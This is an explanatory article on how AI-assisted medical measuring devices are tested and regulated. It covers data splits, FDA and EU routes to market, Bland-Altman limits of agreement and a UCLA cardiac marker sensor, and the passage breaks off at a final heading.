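# Testing AI-assisted medical measuring devices on phantoms and patients, and what the accuracy figures show

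## What is tested, against what, and by whom

A medical measuring device turns a physical signal from the body into a reading that a doctor, nurse or patient can use. A thermometer does this with heat, and a blood pressure cuff with the sounds of blood pushing past a squeezed artery. In older instruments, a short chain of well-understood physics links the signal to the reading. Many newer ones instead use a machine-learning model, which is software whose settings a computer has adjusted on thousands of examples with known answers so that it can produce readings from new people's signals. The link between signal and reading may be weak or only partly understood, so inspecting how such a device works does not show how well it measures. It has to be tested, and makers report very different kinds of tests.

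One example is a wristband with a small lamp and a light detector on its underside. Blood absorbs light, and the amount of blood in the skin rises and falls with each heartbeat, so the detector records a wave. A model uses the shape of the wave to estimate the wearer's systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure in the arteries at each beat), which the wristband displays in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

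### From the bench to the patient

Engineers usually start with a phantom, an artificial object with known properties that they measure in place of a body. For the wristband, it might be a block of silicone, tinted to scatter and absorb light roughly as skin does, with a soft channel through which a pump pushes dark liquid in pulses. The engineers set the pressure, so they know the true value, and they can repeat the same pulse a thousand times. These tests show whether the detector picks up a pulse of a given size, whether two bands from the same production line record the same wave, and how far the signal drifts as the electronics warm up. They show much less about the model, because it was trained on data from human wrists and a silicone block lacks most of what makes one wrist differ from another.

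Researchers then compare the band with a reference device, the instrument or laboratory method whose reading counts as the standard. For blood pressure, that could be a cuff and a trained observer with a stethoscope, or a pressure line inside an artery. Researchers often express how closely the band follows the reference as limits of agreement, a range that should hold about 95% of the differences between the two readings. If the reference is off, a band that follows it closely is off too. Sometimes the comparison is only with a rival product already on sale. Close agreement then shows that the two products give similar readings, but both may be wrong.

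The first people to wear the band are usually healthy volunteers, who are easy to recruit and willing to sit still. Testing on them shows whether the method works on living skin, with hair, sweat and real circulation. It shows little about how the band performs at high blood pressure, because hardly any of the volunteers have it. Even a band that showed 118 for everybody would rarely be far off in a group of healthy students.

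The remaining study tests the device on the people it is meant for. The maker's statement of the device's purpose and users, called its intended use, determines who belongs in this study. If the band is for people under treatment for high blood pressure, the study needs older wearers, including people with stiff arteries, irregular heartbeats or cold hands and people taking several drugs at once. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft advice for makers of AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that makers describe the severity and mix of disease among the people tested, their age, sex and ethnicity, and the conditions of measurement, including whether a patient was walking, resting or standing.

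Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures*, sort the same work by what is tested. Verification tests the sensor, analytical validation tests the algorithm that turns the sensor's data into a clinical measure, and clinical validation tests that measure in the setting where people will use it. They add usability validation because a band that is accurate when a technician straps it on may fail when its owner puts it on. They found the published evidence for algorithms inconsistent and too often insufficient to show that a particular measure is fit for its purpose.

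The maker runs or pays for most of these tests. It does the bench work in its own laboratory, hires a hospital or a contract research company for the studies in people, and chooses the reference, the volunteers and the figures that go into the brochure. Regulators mostly read the results and do not repeat the experiments. Independent groups, often at universities, test some devices once they are on sale.

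### A correct number, a correct diagnosis, a better outcome

Suppose the band passes all of this and its readings stay close to the cuff's. The maker has then supported a claim about measurement. It might want to make a larger claim, that the band detects hypertension (lasting high blood pressure). This calls for another kind of study, in which the reference is a diagnosis, made for instance from a full day of cuff readings, and the band's output is a flag or no flag. Here are invented counts for 200 people:

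| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band flags | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Band does not flag | 16 | 108 | 124 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 108 of 120, or 90%. Both figures are calculated down the columns of the table. A wearer who has been flagged wants the figure along the row, which shows that 64 of the 76 people flagged (84%) have hypertension. This share depends heavily on how common the disease is. Among 1,000 young adults of whom 100 have hypertension, the same band, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 80 of those 100 but also 90 of the other 900, so fewer than half of the people flagged have the disease.

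Sensitivity and specificity change when the maker shifts the threshold. A band that flags everyone above 130 mmHg catches more cases than one that flags from 150, but it also raises more false alarms. To describe a score without fixing a threshold, researchers try every possible one and plot sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. Suppose three people with hypertension score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three people without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The person with hypertension scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A score that doesn't distinguish the groups at all has an AUROC of 0.5,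 and one that separates them completely has an AUROC of 1.0.

Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not reflect some serious measurement errors. A band that reads 20 mmHg too high on every wearer has the same AUROC as a band that reads correctly, but it would send many healthy people to the doctor. Conversely, a band can be within a few mmHg for nearly everyone and still misclassify many wearers if many of them have blood pressure near the threshold.

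Neither claim means that patients do better. Patients benefit only if the flag reaches someone who believes it and the treatment that follows helps. The FDA's draft partly addresses this by distinguishing a model's standalone performance from the performance of the person who works with it. For software that helps doctors read medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' readings with and without the software. A reader study doesn't measure what happens to patients afterwards. To learn whether the wristband prevents strokes, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to the wristband or ordinary care and follow both groups for years. A maker can usually sell a wristband without such a trial.

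### Data for training and data for testing

Developers divide their recordings into training, tuning and test data. They fit the model to the training data, use the tuning data to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will perform on new people. If a team tries fifty versions on the test data and reports the best result, it has used the test data for tuning, and the score overstates how well the model will perform. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning data the "validation set", while the FDA uses "validation" for the final check of the finished device.

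How the maker divides the recordings between training and testing matters as much as whether it does. Suppose 100 volunteers wear the band for a day and each supplies 300 recordings. If a programmer shuffles all 30,000 and sets aside a fifth for testing, nearly every volunteer will appear in both the training and test sets. Pulse waves differ from person to person in fairly stable ways, so the model can learn that a certain wave belongs to somebody whose pressure is usually about 142 mmHg, and give that figure when tested on the same person. The measured error will be small, though the model may have learned almost nothing about pressure. A subject-wise split prevents this by dividing the people, say 80 for training and 20 for testing, so that nobody appears in both sets. It also makes clear that the test covers only 20 people, however many recordings they made.

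Volunteers from one place can still share things that have nothing to do with their blood pressure. For example, one hospital might supply most of the hypertension patients, and its nurses might strap the band on tightly. A tight strap changes the wave, so the model could learn to treat signs of a tight strap as signs of hypertension. A subject-wise split within the same pool of data would then overstate the model's accuracy, because the same nurses also fitted the band on the test patients. Accuracy would drop at a hospital with different habits. The FDA's draft warns that misleading cues are particularly hard to find when they run through both the development data and the test data.

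As a remedy, the draft says that test data should generally come from sites other than those that supplied the development data, and that developers should not have access to the test data while they build the model. A single site is generally not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients, and the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Foreign data need a justification because patients and medical practice may differ from those in the United States.

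Some smaller recommendations in the draft guard against other ways of getting misleadingly good results. Developers may clean their training data, but test data should go through only the processing that the device will apply in real use. A study that drops noisy recordings without saying so doesn't show how the device will perform in practice. The maker should report which version of the model it tested and how that differs from the version it sells. It should also break the results down by subgroup, because a good average can hide poor performance in some of them. A device that estimates a quantity for which an accepted method exists may also need a precision study, to measure how much its readings vary when the same person is measured again or when another operator takes the measurement.

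### Reaching the market in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's route to market depends on its class and on what is already on sale. Most moderate-risk devices go through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. Once the FDA grants it, the new device can serve as a predicate for later ones. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval rather than clearance, and the maker has to supply evidence, normally from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

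Under the 510(k) route, a device with AI can count as equivalent to one without it. According to the FDA's draft, this requires, among other things, that the two have the same intended use and that the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The wristband's maker would therefore look for an earlier cuffless device to use as the predicate, though the FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), also a draft, notes that a new use or technology that does raise such questions may require De Novo classification or premarket approval. A clearance means that the FDA found the device equivalent to its predicate, so how much it shows about accuracy depends on how the predicate was tested and which tests the FDA asked for on the new device.

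The FDA has not yet finalised its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. For fiscal 2026, the guidance was on the agency's B-list, the lower of its two priority tiers. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Finalising the guidance will not make it law. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking, "should" marks a recommendation, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

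One companion document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final and covers models that the maker expects to change after sale. The maker describes in advance the changes it plans and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, those changes do not need a new submission.

### Reaching the market in the European Union

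Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker of a device compiles the evidence, including a clinical evaluation. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body then examines it. Notified bodies are certification organisations that national authorities appoint, and no single European agency clears devices. If the assessment succeeds, the maker puts the CE mark on the device and may sell it throughout the Union. A related regulation covers laboratory tests on blood and other samples.

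The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of rules. According to the International Bar Association, a device is high-risk under the Act if the AI is itself the medical device or a safety component of one, and if a third party must assess the product. Makers of high-risk systems have duties that overlap with good testing practice, including those on accuracy, human oversight, and the quality of training and test data.

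For medical devices those duties apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them by a year from the original date of 2 August 2027. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until 2028 only the older route applies. The certification company DQS (2026) described certification under the device regulations as the only path to market for AI-enabled devices as of March 2026, with no separate assessment under the AI Act.

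After that date a device will have to meet both sets of rules, though the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission is to receive the power to limit AI Act requirements that the device rules already cover. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, expects one integrated procedure for both laws, but worries that its members may need a new designation to carry it out and that the extra year is too short to get one. The arrangement may change again before it starts. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in its statement *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that a pending reform of the device regulations could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether.

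## Why two peak flow meters correlated but did not agree

A comparison with a reference device produces a pair of readings for each person measured, which researchers summarize in a few figures. For decades, medical researchers mostly used the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely the paired readings follow a straight line. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argued that r does not measure agreement and proposed a simple calculation to replace it. Most researchers have since adopted their method. A systematic review, *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, found it in 85% of the comparison studies it covered.

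### Seventeen people and two meters

A peak flow meter measures how fast a person can blow air out, in litres per minute. Bland asked 17 colleagues and relatives to blow twice into a Wright meter and twice into the smaller mini Wright meter, in random order. He chose people with a wide range of peak flows. He collected the data only to demonstrate the method, so the results are not evidence about the two products. The main comparison uses each person's first reading on each meter.

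The correlation between the meters is 0.94, and their readings lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. But some individual pairs differ widely. One person's reading was 178 litres a minute on the large meter and 259 on the mini, and another's was 423 and 350. Bland and Altman suggested that a difference of up to 10 litres a minute would be too small to affect treatment, but only 5 of the 17 pairs are that close.

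Their method starts from the differences. For each person, subtract one reading from the other to get d, then calculate the average difference (the bias), the standard deviation s of the differences, and the limits of agreement:

bias = (sum of the differences) / n

s = √( sum of (d − bias)² / (n − 1) )

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 s

If the differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 95% of them fall between the limits. In the peak flow data, the bias (large meter minus mini) is -2.1 litres a minute and the standard deviation, s, is 38.8. The paper rounds the multiplier 1.96 up to 2, which gives limits of -79.7 and 75.5. The mini meter can read about 80 above the large one or 76 below it, though the paper reverses these directions. A patient who blows 400 on the large meter might get anything from 324 to 480 on the mini. Judged by the bias alone, the meters would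 seem to agree almost perfectly, because large differences in opposite directions cancel out.

Another 17 people would give different limits. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is √(s²/n) for the bias and about √(3s²/n) for each limit, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of people. Each limit is the bias plus or minus 1.96s, so its variance is the sum of the variances of those two terms. The variance of the bias is s²/n. The variance of s is about s²/(2n), and multiplying s by 1.96 multiplies its variance by 3.84, giving about 1.92s²/n. The sum is about 2.92s²/n, which rounds to 3s²/n.

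For the peak flow meters, the standard error of each limit of agreement is 16.3 litres a minute. With 17 people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.12 standard errors either way, so the lower limit could be anywhere from -114 to -45 and the upper one from 41 to 110. Even the most favourable values leave the meters too far apart. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, worked out the intervals for a comparison of two ultrasound methods in 231 pregnant women, where the limits were roughly ±6 mm and each was uncertain by about 0.7 mm. They complained that researchers seldom report these intervals.

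The second blows help explain the disagreement. The person who scored 178 and 259 scored 165 and 268 the second time, so the gap was not a one-off error. Across the group, the differences between repeat readings on the same meter had a standard deviation of 21.6 for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini. If this variation between blows were the only problem, the differences between the meters would have a standard deviation of about 25, but the actual figure is 39. The rest of the disagreement comes from a gap between the meters that varies from person to person and persists on repeat blows, so averaging more blows would not remove it.

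### How r can be high when readings are wrong

A blood pressure device that always reads 20% low would show true values of 100, 120, 140 and 160 mmHg as 80, 96, 112 and 128. These points lie exactly on a straight line, so r is 1, yet the bias is -26 mmHg and every reading is at least 20 mmHg too low. Correlation is perfect when the points lie on any straight line, but agreement requires them to lie on the line where the two readings are equal.

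The other failure concerns the choice of people. Suppose a device has no bias but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 8, and the reference is exact. Then

r = (SD of true values) / √( (SD of true values)² + (SD of error)² )

In a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 8, r is 8/√128, or 0.71. In a group with a standard deviation of 24, r is 24/√640, or 0.95. The same device has limits of agreement of about ±16 in both groups. A maker who recruits some people with very low pressure and some with very high pressure can raise r without improving the device.

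The peak flow data show the same effect. The correlation, r, is 0.88 among people below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above it, but 0.94 for everybody together. Agreement can't be worse in both halves than in the whole. Recruiting widely is still good practice because a device needs testing over its full range, but it makes r uninformative about agreement. Bland and Altman (2003) point to a study of fetal weight by ultrasound in which birthweights had a standard deviation of 1,050 g, against 560 g in an unselected British sample. Including more small babies made the test more thorough but also raised the correlation.

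### Other single figures

Several other statistics repair part of the problem. The concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin introduced in 1989, compares the readings with the line of equality instead of with any straight line:

concordance = 2 × covariance / ( variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)² )

The covariance measures how much the two sets of readings rise and fall together. A difference in average or in scale makes the denominator larger and lowers the result, so the device that reads 20% low scores 0.53 instead of 1. But the coefficient is still higher when the group is more varied.

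The intraclass correlation coefficient is the share of variation in the readings that comes from real differences between people. One version counts a constant offset between two devices as disagreement and another ignores it, so a report has to state which it used. Parker, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, describe a form of the concordance coefficient that equals the intraclass one, and note that it is easy to get an artificially high value. *Validation of a novel multi-exercise approach to isometric resistance training* uses a common scale that labels anything above 0.90 "excellent". The two peak flow meters, with an intraclass coefficient of about 0.95, would be excellent on that scale. Joshi, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Continuous Digital Monitoring of Vital Signs with a Wearable Sensor*, a study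 of 500 hospital patients, described heart-rate agreement as good and gave an intraclass coefficient in support. A nurse who wants to know how many beats a reading may be off needs the limits of agreement instead.

A regression slope shows how much the device's reading rises, on average, when the reference rises by one unit. It is useful for finding errors of scale, since the device that reads 20% low has a slope of 0.8. It does not reflect scatter, and it can mislead when the reference is noisy, because random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted line. Bland and Altman (2003) simulated two equally noisy, unbiased measurements of the same quantity. The slope of one on the other was 0.84, and 0.89 with the axes swapped, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded that either measurement had a scale error.

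The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, in the units of the measurement. Unlike the bias, it does not let positive and negative errors cancel. But it does not show whether a device reads high or low, and a device that is off by 10 every time has the same mean absolute error as one that is right nine times and off by 100 the tenth time. Pulse oximeter makers use a related measure that squares the errors (Arms), and glucose meter makers use one that expresses them as percentages (MARD).

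Here are the figures for the invented devices and the real meters:

| | Reads 20% low | Random error, similar people | Random error, varied people | Peak flow meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (r) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Concordance | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Regression slope | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mean absolute error | 26 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 29 |
| Bias | -26 | 0 | 0 | -2 |
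| Limits of agreement | -36 to -16 | -16 to 16 | -16 to 16 | -80 to 76 |

The slope for the peak flow meters comes from regressing the mini meter's readings on the large meter's, and the last three rows are in the units of each measurement. Testing the device with the random error on a different group of people changes only the correlation and the concordance.

### Error that grows with the reading

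A single pair of limits is suitable only if the device errs by about the same amount across its scale. Many devices err more at high values, so limits calculated from all the readings are too wide at the low end and too narrow at the high end. To check for this, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two readings. If the points spread out to the right, the error grows with the reading. If the points slope, the bias changes with the reading, which statisticians call proportional bias.

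When the error is roughly proportional to the reading, analysts usually take logarithms first or use percentage differences. The limits of agreement then become ratios. In one of the 1986 examples, two ways of measuring the speed of heart muscle contraction from ultrasound gave limits of 0.80 and 1.27, so for about 95% of patients one result was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other.

Switching to percentages sometimes solves only part of the problem. *Validation of a Revised V-Slope Algorithm for Automated First Ventilatory Threshold Detection* compared software with human readers on exercise tests from 262 people. Both estimated the level of oxygen uptake at which breathing starts to speed up out of proportion to effort. The bias was 29 mL of oxygen a minute, the limits of agreement were about -140 to 199 mL, and errors grew with uptake. Percentages evened out the scatter, with limits of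 -11.7% to 16.0%, but the proportional bias remained.

In such cases an analyst can let the limits vary with the reading. One line fitted to the differences gives the bias at each reading, and a second line fitted to the absolute values of the leftover errors gives their average size. The manual for the statistics program MedCalc, *Bland–Altman Plot*, gives the limits as the first line plus and minus 2.46 times the second. The multiplier is 1.96 × √(π/2), because in a normal distribution the standard deviation is √(π/2) times the average absolute error.

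For a warning device, accuracy at high readings may matter most. *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*, a study in hospital patients, found that in intensive care the wearable gave lower breathing rates than conventional measurement when breathing was fast. A pooled average would partly hide this error, and fast breathing is a sign staff want the wearable to catch.

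### Deciding in advance what is close enough

Whether limits of -80 and 76 are acceptable depends on whether errors that large would change what a doctor does, which no formula can determine. Bland and Altman advised deciding this before the study, partly because the answer also determines how many people to recruit. Researchers who see the results first can find reasons to accept whatever error they got. The exercise-test researchers had set their boundary at 100 mL a minute beforehand, so limits of -140 and 199 clearly failed, even though 79% of participants fell inside the boundary.

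A study without such a boundary can report an uninformative result. *Validation of wearable vital signs monitoring* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wearable with a bedside monitor from the same manufacturer, using 208 pairs of readings from 16 healthy volunteers. Its main result was that 94.2% of the differences in pulse rate, diastolic pressure and oxygen saturation fell within the limits of agreement. But the limits are calculated from those same differences, so they contain about 95% of them almost by construction, whether the limits are ±3 or ±30. The informative figure is the share of differences inside a boundary chosen on clinical grounds.

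The coverage probability is the share of paired readings whose difference is small enough not to matter. Parker and colleagues calculated it for a chest band that measures breathing rate, worn by 21 people with chronic lung disease alongside a more accurate instrument. They regarded differences under 5 breaths a minute as unimportant and wanted 95% of readings to meet that standard, but estimated that 63% did.

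### Many readings from few people

Wearables produce thousands of readings from a handful of people, and readings from one person resemble each other. *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual* (Bland and Altman, 2007) cites a comparison of two heart monitors based on 2,390 observations from 7 patients. Despite the number of readings, those data give very little information about how the monitors would differ on another patient.

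Their method separates two sources of variation. Each difference between device and reference is the sum of the overall bias, an amount particular to that person, and a leftover error that changes from reading to reading. They worked through 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 surgical patients, with 3 to 7 pairs each:

1. A standard technique called one-way analysis of variance estimates the variance of the differences within a patient, here 0.171.
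2. The same analysis gives a figure for variation between patients, 4.209, which still contains some of the variation within patients. Subtracting 0.171 and dividing by 4.98 (roughly the number of pairs per patient, adjusted for unequal counts) leaves a between-patient variance of 0.811.
3. The two variances add up to 0.981, and the square root of the total is 0.991.
4. With a bias of 0.60, the limits are 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.991, or -1.3 to 2.5.

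Treating the 60 pairs as if they came from 60 different people gives almost the same answer here, because no patient supplied many pairs. Averaging each patient's readings first gives limits of -1.2 to 2.6, which are also slightly too narrow, because averaging removes some of the error in a single reading.

The distortion can be much greater. For the chest band, Parker and colleagues reported limits of -6.4 to 3.2 breaths a minute from a simple analysis and -11.6 to 8.4 from a model that accounted for the person and the activity. They attributed the difference to ignoring the clustering. Their variance estimates suggest otherwise, because patients differed little from each other (0.96), while activities (7.57) and residual error (17.37) accounted for nearly all the variance. Pooling the readings should therefore hardly have changed the limits. The narrower limits look more like the result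 of averaging each person's 18 or so readings, which would remove most of the error.

Van Slambrouck, Van Kleunen and colleagues (2026), in *A Wireless Photoplethysmography Chest Patch for Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring*, applied a repeated-measures analysis to a harder case. Thirty-two intensive care patients wore a Biobeat patch that estimates five vital signs from light shone into the skin. They wore it for 1,932 hours in total, an average of about 60 hours each. The researchers matched the patch's readings with the median values from bedside monitors over intervals of 5 and 15 minutes, and set accuracy limits in advance.

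For heart rate, the bias was only 0.16 beats a minute, but the limits of agreement were -17 and 17, and 18.8% of readings differed from the reference by more than 10%. The researchers also used an error grid, a chart that sorts errors by the harm a wrong treatment decision could do, and only 0.42% of heart-rate readings fell in its two most dangerous zones. Breathing rate was much worse, with a bias of 3.8 breaths a minute, limits of -6.8 and 14.3, 61.4% of readings more than 10% out, and 18.6% in the dangerous zones. The biases for systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature were -4.7 mmHg, -1.3 percentage points and -0.29°C. The researchers concluded that the patch needs further work before wider clinical use.

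The hours of recording also make the heart-rate limits look more precise than they are. Without gaps, 1,932 hours would contain about 23,000 five-minute intervals. The limits imply a standard deviation of about 8.8 beats, so if all those pairs of readings were independent, the formula √(3s²/n) would put each limit within 0.2 beats of its true value. If most of the variation came from differences between patients, the relevant n would be closer to 32 and each limit would be uncertain by about 5.5 beats. The true uncertainty lies between those two figures and depends on how much of the variation is between patients and how much is within them.

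The 2007 method also assumes that the leftover errors are independent, but an error in one person's reading at 10:00 often persists at 10:05. Bland and Altman (2007) saw signs of this in their own example and left it as an open problem. One way to handle it is to resample whole patients. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* simulated 10,000 trials by drawing patients at random from those in the study, with repeats allowed, and then drawing readings from each. The spread of the limits across the simulated trials shows how uncertain the limits are.

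### Objections to the method

Some of the criticism concerns misuse of the method. The limits of agreement assume that the differences are roughly normal, with a steady bias and spread, and the plot is used to check whether the bias and spread are steady. Bland and Altman (2003) were dismayed that many researchers took the plot to be the whole analysis. They described a paper that cited their method but reported only correlations, with no limits of agreement.

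Other critics think the Bland-Altman plot itself misleads. In *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, Hopkins (2004) simulated a device calibrated by regression, using the equation that best predicts the reference from the raw signal, and then tested on 400 new people. A regression of the reference on the device's readings showed no bias, but the Bland-Altman plot sloped, as if the device read too low in people with high values and too high in people with low ones. Hopkins called the slope an artefact and recommended using regression instead.

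He is right that the slope doesn't prove faulty calibration, but it is more than an artefact. Among everyone for whom such a device displays 150, the true values do average 150. If the group's mean is below 150, however, people whose true value is 150 get readings that average less, because predicting from a noisy signal pulls estimates towards the mean. If the raw signal correlates at 0.9 with an exact reference, people 40 mmHg above average will get readings that average only 32 above. Machine-learning models trained to minimise squared error behave in the same way, so the slope matters to a patient with very high blood pressure.

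A Bland-Altman plot can also hide a real bias when the reference has almost no error of its own. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two…* by simulating true values from 25 to 50 and a noisy device that was nearly right at 25 and 5.5 too low at 50. The Bland-Altman plot showed no slope, but plotting the differences against the reference revealed the bias. They found a similar discrepancy in real data from a smartphone app that estimates calories from photographs of food. The Bland-Altman plot made the app look almost unbiased, while regression on a dietitian's weighed values showed that it overestimated small meals and underestimated large ones.

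*Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) gives a formula in which the slope in their plot disappears when the two sets of readings have the same variance. In the simulation, the device compressed the true range, which lowered the variance of its readings from 52 to 29, and its random error then added 23. The two effects happened to cancel, so the plot showed no slope despite a real bias.

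That 1995 article defended plotting the difference against the average. In 200 pairs of finger and arm blood pressure readings, the difference decreased with the arm reading and increased with the finger reading. Both trends arise largely because a chance error in the reading on the horizontal axis also changes the difference. Plotted against the average, the difference showed only a weak trend (a correlation of 0.17). This argument is good if the standard method is noisy, as an arm cuff is, but has little force if the standard is nearly exact.

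Bland and Altman (2003) seem to have taken this point too far. Other researchers had scanned a phantom, an artificial body of known bone density, and found slopes below 1 between measured and true density, as low as 0.77 for the legs on one machine. Bland and Altman dismissed the tests on these slopes as irrelevant because noise is expected to flatten a regression line. But noise cannot reduce a slope to less than r² times its true value, and r for the legs was 0.990. Noise could therefore explain a drop from 1 to 0.98 at most, and the rest of the drop to 0.77 must be a real error of scale.

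Which plot to trust therefore depends on how noisy each method is, and one reading per person from each device isn't enough to measure that. Bland and Altman recommended in 1986 that researchers use both methods twice on everyone, and in 2003 they regretted that few had done so. *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement* (Taffé, 2022) relies on repeated readings to estimate the probability, at each true value, that the two methods differ by less than a tolerance fixed beforehand. In simulations with 100 people, this approach often worked well with a single reading per person from the new device, provided there were at least five from the reference.

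## An AI-read heart marker test compared with a laboratory analyser

The two peak flow meters were compared as equals, with neither taken as correct. Makers of new devices more often compare them with an established laboratory machine, and readers then tend to take the machine's result as the true value and every difference as the new device's error. Han, Eryilmaz and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for a paper-based test read by neural networks, in *Deep learning-enhanced dual-mode multiplexed optical sensor…*.

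The test measures three proteins in serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots. Troponin I leaks out of damaged heart muscle and is the main marker of a heart attack. CK-MB also rises after a heart attack but disappears sooner, which helps doctors recognise a second one. NT-proBNP rises when the heart walls are under strain, and doctors use it to diagnose heart failure. Concentrations are in picograms (trillionths of a gram) per millilitre, or pg/mL.

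### From serum to a concentration

The test takes 23 minutes:

1. The operator mixes 50 microlitres of serum with gold nanoparticles that carry antibodies against the three proteins, and pours the mixture into the cartridge.
2. The mixture soaks through layers of paper to a membrane 12 mm square with 16 spots. Ten spots carry antibodies that capture one of the proteins (four for troponin, three for each of the others). Two control spots should always react, and four should never react.
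3. A captured protein also binds to the antibody on a gold particle, so gold collects on that spot. The operator washes the rest away.
4. A small camera photographs the membrane under green light, which gold absorbs. More protein makes a darker spot.
5. The troponin particles also carry an enzyme that makes a chemical called luminol glow. The operator adds luminol, waits four minutes and takes a 30-second exposure in the dark. The glow reveals far less troponin than the colour does, but it saturates at high concentrations, where the colour takes over.

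Software divides each spot's brightness by its brightness before the test, subtracts the result from 1 and averages matching spots. This gives ten numbers, one for each of the five kinds of spot in each of two photographs.

Eight small neural networks turn these numbers into concentrations. For each protein, one network first sorts the sample into a range. The ranges are divided at 500 pg/mL for CK-MB, 125 pg/mL for NT-proBNP, and 40 and 1,000 pg/mL for troponin. Samples in the lowest range for CK-MB or NT-proBNP get the result "negative" and no number. For all other samples, a second network, trained only on that range, estimates the concentration. If the two networks' outputs conflict by more than 5%, the result is "undetermined".

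### Samples and accuracy figures

The researchers used leftover serum from 92 patients whom UCLA's hospitals had tested for troponin. They ran each sample on two cartridges and discarded 5 of the 184 results because the control spots looked abnormal. They split the data subject-wise, training the networks on 57 patients and testing them on the other 35. Because few patients had much CK-MB, the researchers also made 19 artificial samples by adding known amounts of CK-MB to serum, and divided these between training and testing.

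The researchers compared only the troponin readings with a commercial hospital analyser, the Beckman Coulter Access 2. They compared CK-MB with a semi-automated laboratory kit (Luminex) and NT-proBNP with a manual antibody test called an ELISA. The coefficient of variation (CV) in the table is the standard deviation of repeat readings as a percentage of their mean.

| | Troponin I | CK-MB | NT-proBNP |
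|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Access 2 analyser | Luminex kit | Manual ELISA |
| Lowest detectable amount, artificial samples (pg/mL) | 0.12 | 409 | 40 |
| CV, artificial samples | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| R² of a curve fitted to the patients' signals | 0.997 (glow), 0.984 (colour) | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| Test readings sorted into the right range | 100% of 68 | 95.5% of 88 | 92.9% of 70 |
| r between network and reference, test readings | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.986 |
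| Readings behind r | 68, from 35 patients | 28, from 6 patients and 9 artificial samples | 33, from 19 patients |
| CV, test readings | 7.9% | 8.6% | 26.1% |
| r with a simple fitted curve instead of networks | 0.983 | 0.935 | 0.969 |

The R² values describe curves fitted to the same patients they are scored on, so they do not show how accurate the test would be on new patients. The r for CK-MB depends mostly on the artificial samples, because six patients can supply at most 12 of the 28 readings. The artificial samples all start from the same serum, so they lack the differences between people that make real blood hard to measure.

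The last row shows how much the AI adds, which is very little for troponin. Han and colleagues suggest that the simple curves did worse because each used a single signal, whereas the networks could combine several. That cannot explain the gain for CK-MB, because the network that estimates CK-MB concentration also uses only one signal, the colour of the CK-MB spots. The gain more likely comes from the network fitting a more flexible curve.

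The paper's main text gives no bias or limits of agreement for any of the three proteins, though a Technology Networks news item, *AI-Powered Sensor Enables Rapid Cardiac Biomarker Testing*, describes the results as "strong agreement with conventional laboratory-based measurements".

### Accuracy where a doctor would act

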